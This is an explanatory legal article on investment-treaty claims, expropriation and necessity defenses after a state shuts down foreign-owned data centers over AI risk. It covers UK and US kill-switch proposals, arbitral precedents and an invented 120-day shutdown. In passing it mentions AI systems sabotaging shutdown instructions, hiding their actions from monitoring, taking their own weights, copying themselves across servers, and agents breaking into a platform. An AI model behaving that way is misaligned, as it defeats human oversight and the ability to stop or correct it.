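# Investment-treaty claims and necessity defenses after a state disables foreign-owned data centers

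## How can a foreign company sue a state for switching off its data center?

An investment treaty is an agreement in which states promise certain treatment to each other's investors. Most are bilateral investment treaties (BITs), which have two parties. West Germany and Pakistan signed the first BIT in 1959, and states have since concluded more than 3,000 investment treaties of all kinds. The host state (the state where the investment lies) usually promises not to take a foreign investor's property without compensation, and to treat the investor fairly. Most treaties also allow the investor to enforce those promises itself by suing the host state before arbitrators, usually for money, in a procedure called investor–state arbitration.

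A foreign-owned data center is a foreign investment in much the same way as a foreign-owned gas pipeline or bank. A government that fears a dangerous AI system might order the owner to switch off a data center, or it might cut the power, seize the data center or destroy the hardware itself. The owner might then bring a claim under an investment treaty. The state would probably answer that it acted out of necessity, or that the treaty left it free to protect its essential security. No tribunal appears to have ruled on such a case.

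The closest precedents come from Argentina's economic collapse of 2001–2002. The government abandoned the peso's one-to-one peg to the dollar and, among other measures, stopped gas companies from charging tariffs calculated in dollars. American investors sued under the 1991 United States–Argentina investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded emergency each time. The arbitrators in CMS, Enron and Sempra rejected that plea, while those in LG&E and Continental Casualty largely accepted it on nearly the same facts.

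### Bringing the claim

Before investment treaties, an injured company depended on its home state (the state whose nationality it holds) to pursue its claim, and that state could decline, settle for a small sum or trade the claim for something else. Under an investment treaty, the company can bring the claim itself. The host state makes a standing offer in the treaty to arbitrate with any investor who qualifies. The investor accepts the offer by filing a claim and doesn't need a separate contract with the state.

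The operator, meaning the foreign company that owns or runs the data center, usually starts by notifying the government of the dispute in writing. Many treaties then impose a waiting period for negotiation, commonly three to six months. Some also require the investor to spend a period in the local courts, or to choose permanently between those courts and arbitration. If talks fail, the operator files a request for arbitration. Many requests go to ICSID, the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, which administered the Argentine cases. ICSID's staff register a request unless the dispute is plainly outside the center's jurisdiction, but they do not decide the outcome. Other investors use a tribunal formed for the one case under the rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law.

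A tribunal normally has three members. The operator picks one, the state picks another, and the two sides try to agree on a president. If they can't agree, an outside authority chooses; at ICSID, this is formally the president of the World Bank. Most arbitrators are practicing lawyers, law professors or retired judges. They don't have to understand machine learning, so each side would bring technical experts and the tribunal would have to decide whom to believe. The Argentine tribunals faced a similar choice when eminent economists on each side disagreed about whether the government had had other options.

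The remedies arbitrators can order are mostly monetary: compensation, interest and legal costs. Tribunals usually start from the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1928 judgment in the Chorzów Factory case, under which reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of the illegal act. A tribunal cannot strike down the law behind a shutdown. It has some power to call for interim measures while a case is pending, but forming a tribunal takes months and the case typically takes several years, so an operator is unlikely to get its servers switched back on through arbitration.

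Awards are fairly easy to enforce in principle. More than 150 states have joined the ICSID Convention, and each must treat the money obligations in an ICSID award like a final judgment of its own courts. The 1958 New York Convention provides similarly for the enforcement of most other awards, though it gives courts some grounds to refuse. Collecting from a state that will not pay is harder, because immunity rules protect embassies, military property and many other public assets.

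An award binds only the parties to it. There is no appeal court above the tribunals, and an ICSID annulment committee can set an award aside only on a few narrow grounds, which do not include an error of law alone. Lawyers on both sides still cite earlier awards constantly, and arbitrators take them seriously. The tribunal in Saipem v. Bangladesh (2007) took the common view that earlier decisions did not bind it, but that it had a duty to follow a consistent series of them unless it had compelling reasons not to. The Argentine awards are not consistent, so in a data-center case the operator could cite CMS and the state could cite LG&E. This makes the wording of the particular treaty and the choice of arbitrators matter more.

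### The order of the questions

A tribunal would work through the claim in roughly this order.

1. Does it have jurisdiction? The operator must be an investor from a treaty party, the data center must count as an investment, and the state must have agreed to arbitrate this kind of dispute.
2. Did the state break a promise in the treaty? The operator might allege expropriation (a taking, or a measure that deprives an investment of substantially all its value), a breach of fair and equitable treatment, or a failure to take reasonable care to protect the investment from harm.
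3. Does a security clause cover the measure? Some treaties contain a provision that leaves a state free to take measures for its essential security interests or public order. Many have none.
4. Does customary necessity excuse the breach? This is a general defense that does not depend on the treaty having a security clause. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, stated its strict conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility.
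5. How much does the state owe?

The operator has to prove the breach and its losses, while the state has to prove its defenses. If the state wins on any of the first three questions, it generally owes nothing for the measures concerned. If it wins on the fourth, lawyers dispute whether it still owes some compensation. Tribunals have also disagreed about how separate the third and fourth questions are.

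Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot justify breaking a treaty by invoking a national law that authorized the shutdown. The law would still matter as evidence, because an operator will find it harder to call a shutdown arbitrary if officials followed published conditions for ordering it, gave written reasons and allowed a court challenge. This is one reason to look closely at the shutdown powers that legislators have proposed in 2026.

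### Shutdown powers in the UK and US bills

The UK proposals would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that would bring data centers under British cyber regulation for the first time. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it would cover standalone data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, and those that a company runs only for its own needs from 10 megawatts. It would also cover operators established abroad if they deliver the service in the UK.

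Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the first shutdown clause, New Clause 12, in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It proposed regulations under which the Secretary of State could direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems that data centers use or deploy. Eleven MPs from several parties and the campaign group Control AI backed the clause, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. New Clause 12 seems never to have reached a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports three votes on amendments when the Commons finished with the bill on June 16, and lists New Clauses 13 and 14. Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) records another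 on Amendment 3.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then put a revised version to the House of Lords, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). He called the powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The trigger is essentially the same in both clauses. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

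- there is a security or operational compromise of relevant network and information systems;
- an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not it acted autonomously;
- the compromise carries a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

A direction could be lawful in Britain even if the danger later turned out to be imaginary, because reasonable belief would be enough. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving the direction.

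Much of the text concerns preparing for a shutdown. Data-center operators would have to install equipment that makes a shutdown possible, keep a secure channel open to the minister and run regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not resume operating until they had reported on the incident and made fixes. Failing to meet these duties would be an offense, and Clement-Jones added a maximum sentence of two years in prison. If officials reasonably believed that someone had committed this offense or was about to, they could close the premises, turn systems off themselves or take any other action necessary to control the risk.

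Notice would come afterwards. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the duty in the clause is to give written notice of "the action taken", with reasons, as soon as reasonably practicable. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and could order compensation. There is an oddity here that an operator's lawyers would notice quickly. In Sobel's text the notice and the High Court route attach to officials' own enforcement action. An operator that simply obeyed a minister's direction to shut down would get neither from the clause, and would have to look for its money elsewhere, perhaps under a treaty. (The Lords version is muddier still: Clement-Jones inserted a subsection on penalties without updating the cross-references, so the duty to give notice now refers to the wrong subsection.)

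The government opposed the Lords clause, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", Mondaq reported. It also argued that blocking models at home would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. That article, an opinion piece by a technology executive, adds that large organizations run thousands of models and services on shared infrastructure, so switching everything off to stop one misbehaving agent could do more damage than the agent. It recommends revoking that agent's access to particular systems instead. An operator could make much the same argument to a tribunal.

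Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on September 4 that ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, from Telecompaper, reports that the government tabled its own amendment on AI cyber incidents on October 19 and will follow it with secondary legislation and an industry consultation. Commentators describe the government's AI provisions very differently. Smith (2026), in the critical piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those who refuse. She argues that a developer anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data center used its model.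 Miller, a security executive who thinks the bill is too weak, describes in *Cyber security* a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He adds that when an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would catch, the minister said he might have to write to her. Neither commentator describes a power to switch off a data center.

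The bill was still not law at the start of December 2026. In a December 1 press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street promised that the government "will pass" it and would table a further amendment on a review of whether the rules should cover government services. British ministers can already make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 for the confiscation or destruction of property, with or without compensation, if a situation meets that act's tests.

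The American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would instead require some AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or stop their own models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would apply to companies that offer others an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these companies to slow, restrict or stop their models after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring systems or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Unintended conduct that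 caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify.

Orders would have to be proportionate. As Anadolu Agency described the bill, officials could first tell a company to limit access, cut the model's computing power or disable a single capability, and only then move to a suspension or full shutdown. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could later seek review in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

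The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3.

A treaty claim depends a good deal on whom these powers reach. Sobel's clause puts duties on data-center operators alone, while Clement-Jones's covers both operators and companies that deploy AI at scale. Under either, a minister could shut down the building itself. The US bill applies to developers and would give officials no direct access to their servers. A foreign company that only rents space to an American developer would keep its electricity and hardware, and would lose only whatever business its tenant stopped doing with it. It could still bring a claim, but would find it harder to show that the state had done something to its investment.

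### An invented shutdown

In this invented example, states A and B have an investment treaty. An operator from state A owns a data center in state B. The data center is worth $2 billion and yields $400 million a year. Officials in state B discover an AI system copying itself across the servers, so they cut the power and keep it off for 120 days. The sudden cut ruins hardware worth $300 million on the first day. Experts later say the danger had ended by day 45.

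If the yield is spread evenly over the year, the operator loses about $1.1 million a day, or roughly $132 million over the shutdown. Of that, $49 million falls in the first 45 days and $82 million in the 75 days after the danger had passed. With the hardware, the total loss is about $432 million, a little over a fifth of the data center's value. This leaves out interest, customers who never come back and the time it takes to replace the servers.

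State B's defense is strongest for the first 45 days, when the threat was real. But most of the money was lost on day one, and the operator will ask why it wasn't allowed an orderly shutdown that would have saved the machines, and why the power stayed off until day 120. State B might reply that the experts are judging in hindsight, and that officials could not have known on day 45 that the emergency was over. Under a law like the UK clauses, it could also argue that the operator could not restart until it had reported on the incident and fixed the cause. How much of the remaining 75 days that would explain depends on whether the operator or the government caused the delay.

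## Which data-center owners could bring a claim, and against which state?

In the hypothetical shutdown, a single operator owned everything and its home state had a treaty with state B. Ownership of a real data center is usually more complicated. One company may hold the land, another the chips and a third the power contract, with lenders financing all of them. Each would have to qualify separately under a treaty by showing that it has an investment and the required nationality, and that the investment is in the territory of the state it is suing.

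### Is there an investment?

Most treaties define an investment broadly. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) gives the example of the 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda. That treaty covers every asset that an investor owns or controls, directly or indirectly, if it has the characteristics of an investment, such as a commitment of capital, an expectation of profit or an assumption of risk. The examples listed in the treaty include companies, shares, loans, leases, licenses and movable property. A few treaties instead use closed lists, which could exclude some digital assets.

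An operator that goes to ICSID has to pass a second test. The ICSID Convention limits the center to disputes over an "investment" but doesn't define the word, so tribunals have had to define it themselves. They usually start with the four criteria from Salini v. Morocco (2001): a contribution of money or other assets, a certain duration, some risk, and a contribution to the host state's economy.

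Arbitrators disagree about how strictly to apply these criteria. In Malaysian Historical Salvors v. Malaysia, a sole arbitrator dismissed a shipwreck salvor's claim in 2007, largely because the work had done too little for Malaysia's economy. An annulment committee set that award aside in 2009. Tribunals outside ICSID tend to drop the economic criterion and look only for contribution, duration and risk, according to Lightfoot and colleagues.

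A working data center should pass either version of the test. Its owner has sunk a lot of money into one place, expects to run it for years, and bears the risk that customers won't come. If different companies own the parts, each part is less certain to pass.

Most treaties cover movable property such as chips, but chips age quickly. The Salini tribunal suggested that an investment should last at least two to five years, and an owner might replace its AI chips about that often. This probably wouldn't hurt an operator that owns the whole site, because tribunals often treat a project as one investment even when no single part would qualify. A company that had only leased out servers for eighteen months would have more trouble showing that it had made an investment.

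Leases, permits and grid contracts can also be investments. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law-firm client alert, points out that a finished building without power, water or an operating permit may have little of its planned value. A government that canceled the grid connection could therefore damage an investment without touching the building. The alert adds that many treaties protect loans, though some exclude short-term commercial credit, and that a lender can't assume it is protected just because the borrower is.

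Stored data is the asset least certain to qualify as an investment. No published award has decided whether it does, and many legal systems don't treat data as property. Besides, most of the data on a cloud operator's servers belongs to its customers. A foreign customer that lost its files could argue that its storage contract was an investment, but a tribunal might well see the contract as the purchase of a service. An AI developer would have a better argument for its model weights, because they look more like a trade secret.

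The claimant must also own the investment when the state acts. Mondaq describes a recent case decided on this point, Andraous v. Netherlands. In 2018 a court in Curaçao declared an emergency at an insurance group, and the central bank took control of it. A former executive brought a claim, but he had transferred his shares to a foundation in 2015. The tribunal dismissed his claim on May 20, 2026, even though the treaty protected "every kind of asset". A data-center group that moves assets among its subsidiaries could lose a claim the same way if the subsidiary that brings it didn't own the assets when the state acted.

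Who owns the servers and who bears the risk of damage to them can determine most of what an operator can claim. In the hypothetical shutdown, ruined hardware made up $300 million of the $432 million loss. If a leasing company from a state with no treaty had owned the servers and carried the risk of damage to them, the operator could have claimed only $132 million.

### Does the owner have the right nationality?

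A company usually has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, though some treaties also require a head office or real business there. A data center's direct owner is often a local company, which is normally a national of the state it would want to sue. Its foreign parent can avoid this problem by suing over its shares in the local company. CMS, for example, held just under 30% of an Argentine gas-transport company and brought its claim as a shareholder.

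Most treaties cover shares that a parent company holds through subsidiaries in third states, as White & Case's *Server wars* explains, so a group can often add a holding company in a country with a suitable treaty. The firm claims that investors can generally find protection this way in almost any jurisdiction. It sells advice on such structures, and its claim is too optimistic for a few host states with almost no treaties.

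Even local owners have sometimes been able to sue their own state through a company incorporated abroad. In Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine (2004), Ukrainians owned 99% of the Lithuanian company that sued Ukraine. Two of the three arbitrators let the claim proceed because the treaty defined a company's nationality only by where it was incorporated. The tribunal's president dissented, arguing that the arbitration system exists for international investment, not for Ukrainians suing Ukraine.

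States have responded with denial-of-benefits clauses, which typically let a host state refuse protection to a company that has no substantial business in its supposed home state and whose real owners come from elsewhere. Tribunals have split on when a state must invoke such a clause. In Plama v. Bulgaria (2005), the tribunal held that Bulgaria could deny benefits only for the future, so a denial after the dispute arose came too late. In Pac Rim v. El Salvador (2012), the tribunal accepted a denial under a different treaty after the investor had already filed. An operator that relies on a mailbox company would need to know whether its treaty lets the state deny benefits after a claim is filed.

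A group that sets up a holding company to gain treaty protection also has to do so before the dispute is foreseeable. The leading case is Philip Morris v. Australia. The Australian government announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company, which then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the case. It found the claim to be an abuse of rights because the dispute was foreseeable when Philip Morris restructured and the main purpose was to gain treaty protection. The tribunal considered a dispute foreseeable once there was a reasonable prospect that the measure would materialize.

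It would be hard to fix the date on which a dispute over an AI shutdown became foreseeable. Suppose the American owner of a British data center had inserted a Singaporean holding company the week after Sobel proposed New Clause 12. Britain could argue that the dispute was already foreseeable, but Sobel was a backbencher and the government did not support his clause. An announcement by ministers that they would take the power would be much closer to the facts of Philip Morris, and a warning to that operator after an incident on its servers would be closer still. An operator that restructures merely because governments might someday fear AI is probably safe. Quinn Emanuel advises that a group may choose a jurisdiction for its treaties if it does so in good faith before a dispute is foreseeable.

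### Is the investment in the right territory?

A treaty normally protects investments that investors of one party make in the territory of the other. A data center is easy to locate in a state's territory because it stands on land and draws power from a local grid, but it is harder to show that companies using it from abroad have invested there.

Tribunals have accepted fairly limited connections between an investment and the host state. In SGS v. Philippines, a Swiss company did most of its work outside the Philippines, but the tribunal found a sufficient connection because the company had a liaison office there that employed several people. In Apotex v. United States, a Canadian drug company prepared its products in Canada for sale in the American market, and the tribunal treated this as ordinary trade rather than investment. An AI developer that rents servers in state B and has staff or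 a subsidiary there is more like SGS. If it only sells chatbot subscriptions to people in state B, its position is closer to Apotex's, even if it loses many customers in a shutdown.

Bayview v. Mexico is the most relevant case on cross-border harm. Texan irrigation districts complained that Mexico was holding back water that should have reached them through the Rio Grande. Their farms and water rights were in Texas. The tribunal held that the North American Free Trade Agreement gave no claim to investors whose investments were "wholly confined to their own national States", as quoted by Lightfoot and colleagues. Even if Mexico caused the loss, the Texans had no claim under the agreement because they had invested nothing in Mexico.

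### Who ordered the shutdown?

In the simplest case, a host state cuts the power to a data center on its own soil, and an owner that passes the three tests can sue that state. The owner could also sue the state if a local authority cut the power, since the conduct of provincial and municipal bodies can count as the state's own.

The host state might also act because another government asked it to. Suppose state C discovers a dangerous system running in state B and persuades B to switch it off. The operator can still sue B, because B's officials gave the order, though C's request may help B show that the danger was real. The operator can't bring a treaty claim against C, where it has no relevant investment. Under international law, a state can be responsible for directing, coercing or knowingly assisting another state's wrongful act, but such claims are between governments.

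If state C acts alone and hacks or bombs the servers, the operator normally has no treaty claim against it. The treaty between A and B does not bind C. A treaty between A and C, if there is one, normally protects only what A's investors have invested in C, and C's offer to arbitrate covers only those investments. The Texan farmers lost for much the same reason. The operator could still consider a claim against state B for failing to protect the data center, though an attack by someone else would not by itself make B liable.

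The last possibility is that the operator obeys its own government. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the US government could order an American developer to stop its models, including copies running on its servers abroad. An investment treaty lets the developer sue the foreign state but not the United States, so it would have to use American courts. A foreign landlord that lost the developer as a tenant couldn't bring a treaty claim against the United States either, because its building isn't there. A Singaporean shareholder in the developer might be able to, because its shares are in an American company and the US–Singapore free trade agreement allows investor claims.

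### The Crimea exception

In one group of cases, investors have won treaty claims against a state for losses outside its recognized borders. After Russia occupied and annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian companies lost bank branches, gas stations, airport facilities and energy infrastructure there (*Crimea Arbitration Awards and the Complex Path to Enforcement in U.S. Courts*, Global Arbitration News, 2026). They sued under the 1998 treaty between Russia and Ukraine. They had to argue that Crimea was Russian "territory" under the treaty, while their own government insisted it was still part of Ukraine.

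In Stabil v. Russia, a case about gas stations, the tribunal found that Russia had established effective control over Crimea "by taking physical control coupled with legal steps" (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Award on Jurisdiction*, 2017). It took no view on whether the annexation was lawful. Russian forces had consolidated control by the end of February 2014. In March, Russia signed a treaty admitting Crimea and passed a law creating new courts there, and in April a new Crimean constitution took effect.

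The tribunal then considered the word "territory", which legal dictionaries commonly define by jurisdiction and control, without requiring lawful sovereignty. It read the treaty's phrase "in accordance with international law" as describing only the maritime zones mentioned just before it. Ukraine supported this reading while maintaining that the occupation was illegal. Russia took no part beyond sending letters, in which it claimed Crimea as its own and denied that the treaty applied there.

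*Jurisdiction Ratione Loci*, a survey of the Crimea litigation, counts eleven known arbitrations as of July 2025. The tribunals adopted the effective-control reading in every public award, and the Swiss, Dutch and French courts that reviewed awards did not overturn that reading. At least five tribunals also held that Russia could not claim Crimea as its own while denying its treaty obligations there. In the largest of these cases, Naftogaz, the tribunal awarded about $4.2 billion.

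In the Everest Estate case, the Dutch Supreme Court agreed in December 2024 that Crimea counted as Russian territory, but it overturned the appeal court's judgment because that court had not properly considered Russia's evidence that the investments were tainted by illegality. A state might make the same objection against an operator that had imported its chips unlawfully.

Maja Stanivuković, the dissenting arbitrator in Naftogaz, objected that the assets had begun as domestic investments by Ukrainians in Ukraine, which the treaty had never protected. The scholar Patrick Dumberry has argued that the tribunals should have declined jurisdiction. Wuschka defends the tribunals in *Investment tribunals adjudicating claims relating to occupied territories*. He thinks hearing the claims serves other states' duty not to recognize an annexation better than declining them would. The investors' position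 now looks fairly secure where a state has annexed territory, though all the cases come from one treaty and one annexation.

The reasoning in the Crimea cases would not extend to a remote shutdown, because those tribunals examined who controlled a geographical area. A foreign agency with administrator access to every server in a data center controls some machines, while the host state still runs the police, courts and power grid around them. A missile strike involves even less control. An army that occupied a region for a year and closed its data centers would be much closer to the Crimea cases, especially as the survey reports that two tribunals based Russia's obligation on the occupation alone. A raid in which soldiers held one building for a weekend would probably not be enough. Even after a long occupation, the operator would need a treaty between its home state and the occupier.

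If the owner has no treaty claim, it is left to governments to bring one. The state under attack can claim for the violation of its territory, and the owner's home state can sometimes claim for the owner's loss. But in Barcelona Traction (1970), the International Court of Justice held that the right to claim for harm to a company normally belongs to the company's own national state, even if its shareholders are foreign. If a local subsidiary owned the data center, the parent's government might therefore have no claim.

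The court also needs the consent of both states. It had that consent when the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda for invading and occupying its territory, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council created a commission that eventually paid out about $52 billion, some of it to companies whose governments had submitted claims for them. Both remedies depended on political conditions that no data-center operator could count on.

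### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third in Bahrain damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited the data centers' support for American military and intelligence networks. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iranian state media pointed to AI systems on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude. It describes the strikes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a very large company that rents out computing worldwide.

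The strikes knocked out two of the three availability zones in AWS's Emirati region. AWS designs these separate groups of data centers to back one another up, so customers lost their backup as well. Fires broke out, the water used to put them out did more damage, and authorities cut the power, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. In September AWS announced that it could not restore access to resources and data that customers had kept only in its Bahrain region. It had also failed to recover what was in one of the Emirati zones and was still working on the other two, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

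Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* compares Amazon's position in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The United States has had an investment treaty with Bahrain in force since 2001, but it has only a 2004 framework agreement on trade and investment with the Emirates, and that agreement contains no protections for investors. An American company that complained, for instance, that officials had cut the power for too long could therefore take Bahrain to arbitration but not the Emirates. Whether Bahrain would owe anything depends on the treaty's clause on war losses and on how far a state has to protect investors from outside attack.

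According to the analysis, Amazon has no treaty protection in the Emirates because AWS is headquartered in the United States. That is right if Americans own the Emirati business directly, but the answer could change if the chain of ownership runs through another country. For example, Britain has had an investment treaty with the Emirates since the 1990s, so a British holding company in the chain might have been able to sue.

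Amazon would have no claim against Iran under U.S. or Iranian investment treaties. The two countries have no investment treaty with each other, the data centers were not in Iran, and Iran never controlled the land they were on.

### The largest gaps in coverage

About 2,600 investment treaties are in force. Some cover many pairs of states at once, but the 193 members of the United Nations form more than 18,500 pairs, and a great many of those have no investment treaty between them. Some of these pairs involve the richest countries and the biggest data-center markets.

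| Owner | Location of the data center | Treaty claim against the host state? |
|---|---|---|
| American | Bahrain | Yes |
| American | United Arab Emirates | No |
| American | UK, Ireland, Germany or France | No |
| American | Poland, Romania and seven other EU members in central and eastern Europe | Yes |
| Canadian | United States | No |
| From one EU state | Another EU state | Very difficult since 2018 |
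| Any foreign company | Brazil | No |
| Domestic company | Anywhere | No |

The table assumes direct ownership. Domestic owners are the largest group without a treaty claim. The US Constitution protects an American company with a data center in Virginia against uncompensated takings, but the company can't bring a treaty claim against its own government. If officials shut down that data center and a foreign-owned one next door, the foreign owner might be able to go to an international tribunal, while the American company could go only to US courts.

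American owners have no investment treaty to rely on in most of western Europe. The British kill-switch clauses, for example, would have covered American-owned data centers in London, but the United States has no investment treaty with Britain. An American owner that held its London data center through a Singapore company could bring a claim under Britain's treaty with Singapore. This would not work in Ireland, which hosts many American data centers but has no bilateral investment treaty in force.

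The United States has older commerce treaties with several western European countries, including Italy, Germany and the Netherlands, but only governments can sue under them. In 1968, the mayor of Palermo requisitioned a factory belonging to the American company Raytheon. The United States later sued Italy under their treaty, and a chamber of the International Court of Justice ruled for Italy in 1989.

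Canadian owners can no longer bring investment-treaty claims against the United States. The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020 did not preserve investor claims between the two countries, and the grace period for older investments ended in 2023.

European owners could once rely on many bilateral investment treaties (BITs) between EU states, but rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have weakened that protection. In Achmea (2018), a case between a Dutch insurer and Slovakia, the court held that the arbitration clause in the Dutch-Slovak BIT was incompatible with EU law. Twenty-three member states then agreed in 2020 to terminate the BITs among themselves. In Komstroy (2021), the court extended its reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral treaty for energy investments that might otherwise have covered a data center's private power plant.

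Many arbitrators have kept hearing claims under the energy treaty anyway, and investors have kept winning. But investors have trouble collecting inside the EU, where courts have grown hostile to such awards. Quinn Emanuel reports that they now look for state assets in Australia, Britain and the United States. A German company with a data center in Spain would struggle to win an award in the first place, because the treaty protects energy investments and a data center mostly consumes energy.

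## Which treaty promises would a forced shutdown break?

A state needs a defense only if it has broken a promise. State B therefore has good reason to argue first that its 120-day shutdown complied with the treaty, because the operator must prove a breach and the treaty's tests are easier for a state to meet than those for customary necessity.

Most investment treaties contain the same few promises. The 1999 treaty between the United States and Bahrain is a convenient example because it protects American-owned data centers in Bahrain, where a strike has already damaged one. The U.S. Senate's *Investment Treaty with Bahrain* (2000) contains the treaty's text and a State Department commentary.

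### Expropriation

Under Article 3 of the Bahrain treaty, a state may expropriate an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and if it pays the investment's market value. Stopping a dangerous AI system would easily count as a public purpose, but the state would still owe the investor that market value.

Seizure is the clearest case of expropriation. State B would expropriate the data center if its officials moved into the building and permanently gave the servers to a national laboratory. Destruction can also count as expropriation. Lightfoot and colleagues treat it as a form of indirect expropriation, in which the owner loses the property although nobody else acquires it.

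Expropriation is harder to prove after a forced closure, because the operator still owns the data center and expects to reopen it. Tribunals usually ask whether the state has taken away substantially all of the investment's value. In CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra, the gas companies lost heavily when Argentina abandoned dollar tariffs, but they still owned and ran their businesses. All four tribunals found no expropriation.

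S.D. Myers v. Canada is one of two awards from 2000 that discussions of temporary losses usually start with. An American company planned to collect toxic waste (PCBs) in Canada and treat it in Ohio. Canada banned the export of PCBs, which delayed the venture by about eighteen months, and the company lost its head start on Canadian competitors. The tribunal said that a temporary deprivation could sometimes be an expropriation, but that this one wasn't, because the company had only suffered a delay and Canada had neither gained from the ban nor transferred property to anyone else.

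In Wena Hotels v. Egypt, a state-owned company forcibly took over two hotels that it had leased to Wena, a British firm. It held them for nearly a year, and much of the furniture was gone when Wena got them back. The tribunal found an expropriation even though Wena had recovered the hotels, as IAReporter's *Looking Back* notes.

Only the shorter deprivation was therefore an expropriation. The number of months seems to have mattered less than the fact that someone else occupied Wena's hotels, while S.D. Myers only had to wait. Wena is also weaker support for temporary expropriation than it first appears. The company later asked for a ruling on whether the award meant a total and permanent loss of its ownership rights (*Wena Hotels Ltd v. Arab Republic of Egypt*, 2020), and in 2005 a second tribunal decided that it did.

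The shutdown in state B looks much more like S.D. Myers. The operator kept its building, got its power back after 120 days and lost a little over a fifth of the data center's value, so an expropriation claim for the whole site would probably fail. The claim would be stronger if officials had occupied the building and run the servers, even for the same 120 days.

The operator's best reply comes from LG&E. That tribunal said an expropriation must generally be permanent, but made an exception for investments whose success depends on certain things happening at specific times. A data center might qualify if the shutdown made it miss the only delivery date in its main contract and the lender then foreclosed. Its chips also lose value quickly, so an eighteen-month closure would do more permanent damage to it than to a gas pipeline.

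The operator could also try to treat the ruined servers as a separate investment. Their value fell from $300 million to roughly nothing, a nearly total deprivation. But tribunals often judge the effect on the business as a whole, and the operator would probably have described the site as one investment to establish jurisdiction. A different company that owned only the servers wouldn't have this problem.

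### Police powers

Even a measure that destroys an investment's value may not be an expropriation if the police powers doctrine applies. Under that doctrine, the state owes no compensation for regulation that is in good faith, non-discriminatory, proportionate and for public welfare.

Methanex v. United States (2005) arose from California's ban on a gasoline additive that was leaking into drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company, made one of the additive's ingredients. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in that way. The tribunal was impressed that California had relied on a university study that went through public hearings and peer review.

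Chemtura v. Canada (2010) concerned lindane, a pesticide that Canadian regulators phased out because of its health risks. The American manufacturer argued that the scientific review was a sham. The tribunal disagreed and said its job was not to second-guess a specialized agency's science. It also found that lindane made up too little of the company's Canadian sales for the loss to be substantial, so the expropriation claim would have failed even without the police powers doctrine.

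Philip Morris v. Uruguay (2016) concerned rules that required health warnings on 80% of each cigarette pack and allowed only one variety per brand. The tribunal again found no substantial deprivation, and held that the rules were in any case a valid exercise of police powers. Uruguay had done little research of its own on the rules, but the tribunal said Uruguay didn't need to, because it could rely on evidence gathered internationally under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty.

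These awards help state B, but none involved an emergency, and the regulators in all three had time to build a record. An official who cuts the power in an emergency has perhaps a few pages of logs and a phone call from an engineer. Following Philip Morris, state B could also rely on another country's tests of the same AI system, which would help a government with few AI experts of its own.

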